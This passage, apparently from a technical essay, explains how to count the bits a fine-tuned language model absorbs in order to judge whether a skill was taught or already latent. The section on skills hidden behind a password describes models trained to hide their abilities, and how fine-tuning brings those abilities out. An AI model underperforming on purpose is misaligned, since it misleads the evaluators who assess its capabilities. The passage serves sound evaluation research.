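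A rough calculation makes a reduction of that size plausible. There are 100 products of two single digits, and specifying which of 37 possible values each one has takes up to 5.2 bits, so the multiplication table takes about 520 bits. A model that already knows the table only has to learn that the new task calls for multiplication. If multiplication is one of a thousand equally likely abilities, identifying it takes about 10 bits, roughly a fiftieth as many.

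This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the target task stays the same and only the model's earlier knowledge changes. Testers can use the same intervention to check whether a model lacked a particular skill. For example, a tester might suspect that a model needed 2,000 bits to learn a laboratory calculation because it could not convert units. The tester can teach the model unit conversion separately and repeat the measurement. If the EDL of the calculation drops sharply, unit conversion was one of the skills the model lacked. If the EDL barely changes, the model could already convert units, or the calculation did not depend on that skill.

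### Bits per trained parameter

Donoway and colleagues also divide EDL by the number of trained parameters. When this ratio is above a threshold, a small adapter performs clearly worse than full fine-tuning. They put the threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicited skills and more than 1 for taught skills.

The threshold for taught skills makes sense given how much an adapter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and the adapters that Tan and colleagues filled with random tokens mostly held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. An adapter that must store more than 1 bit per parameter is approaching those limits.

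Storage cannot explain the lower threshold. At 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, an adapter uses at most a twentieth of its capacity, and Tan and colleagues found that adapters on pretrained and untrained models hold similar amounts. Small adapters must fall behind for another reason, such as having too few directions in which to change the model. If adapters began to fail below 10,000 parameters whatever the skill, an elicited skill with an EDL of 500 bits would have a threshold of 0.05 bits per parameter, and a taught skill with an EDL of 20,000 bits would have a threshold of 2. The thresholds would differ only because the EDLs do, so dividing by the number of parameters would add no evidence.

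The ratio can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose two skills each have an EDL of 1,380 bits. The first needs an adapter of 30,000 parameters, which gives 0.05 bits per parameter, and the second needs only 1,000, which gives 1.4. By the thresholds, the second skill was taught, although a skill that takes only a tiny change to the model is usually more likely to have been there already.

The limit also depends on where the adapter is placed. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters on the attention layers held only 0.53 bits per parameter, so they would be full long before a taught skill reached 1 bit per parameter.

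The thresholds come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may behave differently. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to full fine-tuning. If the same holds for supervised training and EDL stays the same, the threshold in bits per parameter rises with model size. Donoway and colleagues regard the exact values and the theory behind them as open questions. The thresholds are more useful for choosing an adapter size than for deciding where a skill came from.

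### Misleading curves

The shape of the EDL curve is better evidence than the ratio, but a tester can misread it in several ways. The most likely mistake is to stop too early. Suppose the model knows no French and also expects a different answer layout, which takes 10 bits and which it learns from the first example. EDL per example is then roughly

10/n + 0.0013 × n

for small datasets. It falls until about 88 examples and only then starts its long climb towards 3.9 bits. Someone who stops at 64 examples sees a curve that only falls. The test scores reveal the mistake, because the model still cannot translate. Testers should extend the series until the score stops improving, and should teach the layout beforehand.

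A low learning rate can produce the opposite error, making a skill the model already has look taught. Suppose training on such a skill lowers the loss in a straight line from 6 bits to 1 over the first 100 examples. With a single pass through the data, EDL per example rises from about 0.3 bits with 10 examples to 2.5 with 100, as it would for a taught skill. If every run instead continues until the loss reaches 1, EDL per example falls from 4.8 bits to 2.5. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence on the training procedure as a feature, but it makes it harder to decide whether the skill was taught. The tester should train every run to its best held-out loss, choose the learning rate with the shortest code length, and check that the curve keeps its shape when the settings change.

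Noise is worst at the start of the curve, where the shapes differ most. Donoway and colleagues show that the error in EDL per example shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so it is about ten times smaller with 400 examples than with 4. For the smallest runs, a tester should average over many random choices of examples.

Partial knowledge hardly changes the curve's shape. If the model already knows 90 percent of the French words, the coverage formula still gives a rise to a peak at 8,950 examples, but the peak is a tenth as high and the total is 6,500 bits instead of 65,000. A rise therefore shows that the model was missing some pieces, and the size of the total shows how many.

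### Skills hidden behind a password

Password-locked models provide a test with a known answer, because the skill was already there in every case. Greenblatt and colleagues hid the programming skill of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by training it to imitate Pythia-1B's poor answers when the prompt lacked the password. They also locked models' skills in mathematics, MMLU questions, and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code.

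Counting bits leads to the conclusion that the skill was already there, even where counting examples does not. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations was not much better than fine-tuning on 4. A single 600-bit program does not contain enough information to turn a poor programmer into a good one. MMLU needed a few hundred labels, which also carry about 600 bits in total. The answers to the roughly 3,100 held-out questions would take up to 6,200 bits, and the training labels were for different questions.

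Limits on information do not explain why MMLU took hundreds of examples. Suppose the hidden behavior gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the visible behavior gives it 0.3. Each correct label is twice as likely under the hidden behavior, which is 1 bit of evidence for it. An ideal learner that initially gave the hidden behavior a 1 in 1,000 chance would be fairly sure of it after about 15 labels. Gradient descent needed many times more, so fine-tuning can use far more bits than are needed to choose between the two behaviors.

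Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which are often wrong. The models became better than Llama 7B but stayed below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they received. On critiques, even the good reference answers left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well. When the demonstrations came from the strong model whose behavior the researchers had hidden, the locked models always came close to their hidden level. A model that stays weak after fine-tuning may therefore still have the skill, and a tester should try other demonstrations before deciding.

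If a teacher's mistakes are random, a student can learn the rule behind the correct answers from the demonstrations and make fewer mistakes than the teacher. Beating the teacher therefore doesn't prove that the student already had the skill, though it is stronger evidence when the teacher's mistakes are systematic.

Fine-tuning also unlocked skills that the demonstrations did not cover. Training on an easily recognizable subset of problems restored performance on others, and in some cases training on one task unlocked a skill hidden behind a different password. This transfer is good evidence that fine-tuning elicited skills the model already had.

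A model's failure to show a skill when prompted is weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Hofstätter et al. (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built another kind of model with hidden skills and found that only fine-tuning brought out the hidden coding skill. They recommend that testers prefer fine-tuning where they can use it.

In these tests the skill is always already there, so a method that answered "already there" every time would get a perfect score. To calibrate a method, testers also need cases in which the skill was certainly absent, such as planted codes, invented procedures, and the multiplication task before the model learned its tables.

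### The verdict table

To decide whether fine-tuning taught a given starting model the skill, the tester compares the bits supplied and absorbed with the bits that a similar model without the skill would need to learn it. The tester can estimate the bits needed from the shortest known program for the skill, or from how many bits the same model takes to learn invented procedures of similar difficulty. The cases below apply when the model performs well after fine-tuning, the test covers the whole skill, and the tester has subtracted the EDL of layout and other habits.

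| Bits needed without the skill | Bits supplied | Bits absorbed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 600 | At most 600 | Already there, unless practice supplied it |
| 65,000 | 200,000 | 300 | Already there |
| 65,000 | 200,000 | 25,000 | Partly there |
| 65,000 | 200,000 | 60,000 | Taught |
| 200 | 5,000 | 150 | Undecided |
| Unknown | 4 million | Not measured | Undecided |

Measuring EDL is unnecessary for the top row, because 600 bits cannot contain a 65,000-bit skill. In the row with 200 bits, the skill is so small that an error in the allowance for wording or layout could account for all 150 absorbed bits. The last row describes the 817 competition solutions in LIMO, for which nobody has a good estimate of how many bits the skill takes.

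A low count of absorbed bits (EDL) is stronger evidence that the skill was already there than a high count is that fine-tuning taught it. Slow training, large batches and unfamiliar wording all raise EDL without adding to the skill, so a latent skill can look taught. If the examples cover the whole skill and training stopped before the model overfit, few things make EDL much lower than it would be if the model had lacked the skill. Before concluding that the skill was taught, the tester should look for further evidence of teaching, such as a curve that rises and then peaks, or an older model that improves much less on the same data.

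### 208 bits of grade-school mathematics

A 13-number update took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91 percent on GSM8K, and it is fairly clear that the skill was already there. The update takes up only 208 bits. A model that could not solve word problems would need far more than that to learn the meanings of words, arithmetic and how to plan a solution. The rewards could have supplied up to about 52,000 bits, so that figure alone would not show whether the skill was taught.

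The model made about 90,000 attempts during training, but whatever it learned from them had to fit in the same 208 bits. Anyone with the starting model can rebuild the final one from those bits without repeating the practice, so the practice cannot have added knowledge that takes more than 208 bits to state. The practice may still have been necessary to find the right 13 numbers.

The verdict covers only the gain on this test, whose size is uncertain because the sources give 76 and 88.2 percent as starting scores. On harder problems the picture is more mixed. Morris and colleagues report these scores for Qwen2.5-7B on two of their six benchmarks:

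| Trained numbers | Size at 16 bits | MATH500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 64.6% | 25.7% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 74.6% | 27.1% |
| 49 | 784 bits | 74.2% | 26.6% |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 76.6% | 37.1% |
| All 7.6 billion | – | 78.2% | 38.6% |

On MATH500, 208 bits recovered about three quarters of the gain from full training. On Minerva, the same number of bits recovered about a tenth of the gain, and 196 numbers (3,136 bits) recovered most of it. Part of that jump may be luck, and the baseline comes from another team, but 3,136 bits could hold two rules the size of the checksum or about 240 vocabulary entries. A careful tester would conclude that most of the skill Minerva measures was already there and that training may have added a few techniques.

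More mathematical pretraining did not always reduce the number of bits needed. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the version of the same model with extra mathematics training, started at 65.5 percent on GSM8K. It reached 72.5 percent with 196 trained numbers, 86 percent with 392, and 90.2 percent with full training. This model is unlikely to have known less arithmetic than the version without the extra training. A more plausible explanation is that its habits of answering were further from what the test rewards, and changing those habits also takes bits.

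### One long trace of an invented checksum

The opposite case is a procedure the model cannot have seen before. Suppose a trainer draws a checksum rule at random from 2^1,200 equally likely rules and fine-tunes a model on a single 1,600-bit trace, and the model then computes the checksum correctly for new numbers. The random draw makes it practically impossible that the model already had the skill, but most people judging by the number of examples would say it did.

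Counting bits gives the right answer here because the trace supplied more bits than the rule needs. If the trace uses a terse, fixed notation, the finished model might need 350 bits to encode a new trace, mostly for small choices of wording. EDL is then 1,600 − 350 = 1,250 bits, which is enough to hold the rule, so the conclusion is that fine-tuning taught it. This estimate is fairly reliable because, with one training example, an error in the test loss is counted only once.

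With a wordier trace, the finished model might still need 1,300 bits to encode a new trace, and EDL would be only 300 bits. A model that absorbed 300 bits but follows a 1,200-bit rule without mistakes must have got the rest elsewhere. The tester should question whether the rule was really random. The trainer may have taken it from a published standard, or built it from familiar steps that the model can describe in 200 bits. Finding out how the trainer chose the rule would answer this better than another measurement.

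The shape of the curve is misleading in this case. The total stays at 1,250 bits with one, two, four and eight traces, so EDL per example falls from 1,250 to 625, 313 and 156. An elicited skill produces the same steady fall, but here it happens because a single trace covers the whole procedure and later traces repeat it. When each example is long, testers should therefore rely on the total rather than the shape. They can restore the rise expected of a taught skill by splitting the traces and training on single steps, so that no example shows the whole rule.

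### When there are no demonstrations

There is no settled method yet for measuring the general skill a model absorbs in reinforcement learning, so the tester has to combine limits from different sources. The skill was already there if a small update reproduces the gain, as in the mathematics case, or if the rewards could not have supplied the skill and the model made few attempts. After a long run with a large update, the model may have already had the skill or gained it by practice, as self-play programs do, and the tester cannot tell which from the reward count.

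One way to tell whether the skill was taught or already there is to run a second, supervised experiment. The tester has the trained model write solutions to new problems, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the starting model on them, and measures the EDL of that run. If the copy catches up after absorbing a few dozen bits, the starting model was close to having the skill. If the copy has to absorb tens of thousands, the starting model probably lacked something, even though the rewards supplied far fewer bits.

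This estimate is too high when reinforcement learning has changed the model's style, because the copy has to learn the new style along with any new technique. Scoring only the final answers would not solve this, since it would leave out the reasoning that contains the technique. The tester can reduce the problem by first fine-tuning the copy on solutions to very easy problems, written in the new style, and counting only the bits it absorbs after that.
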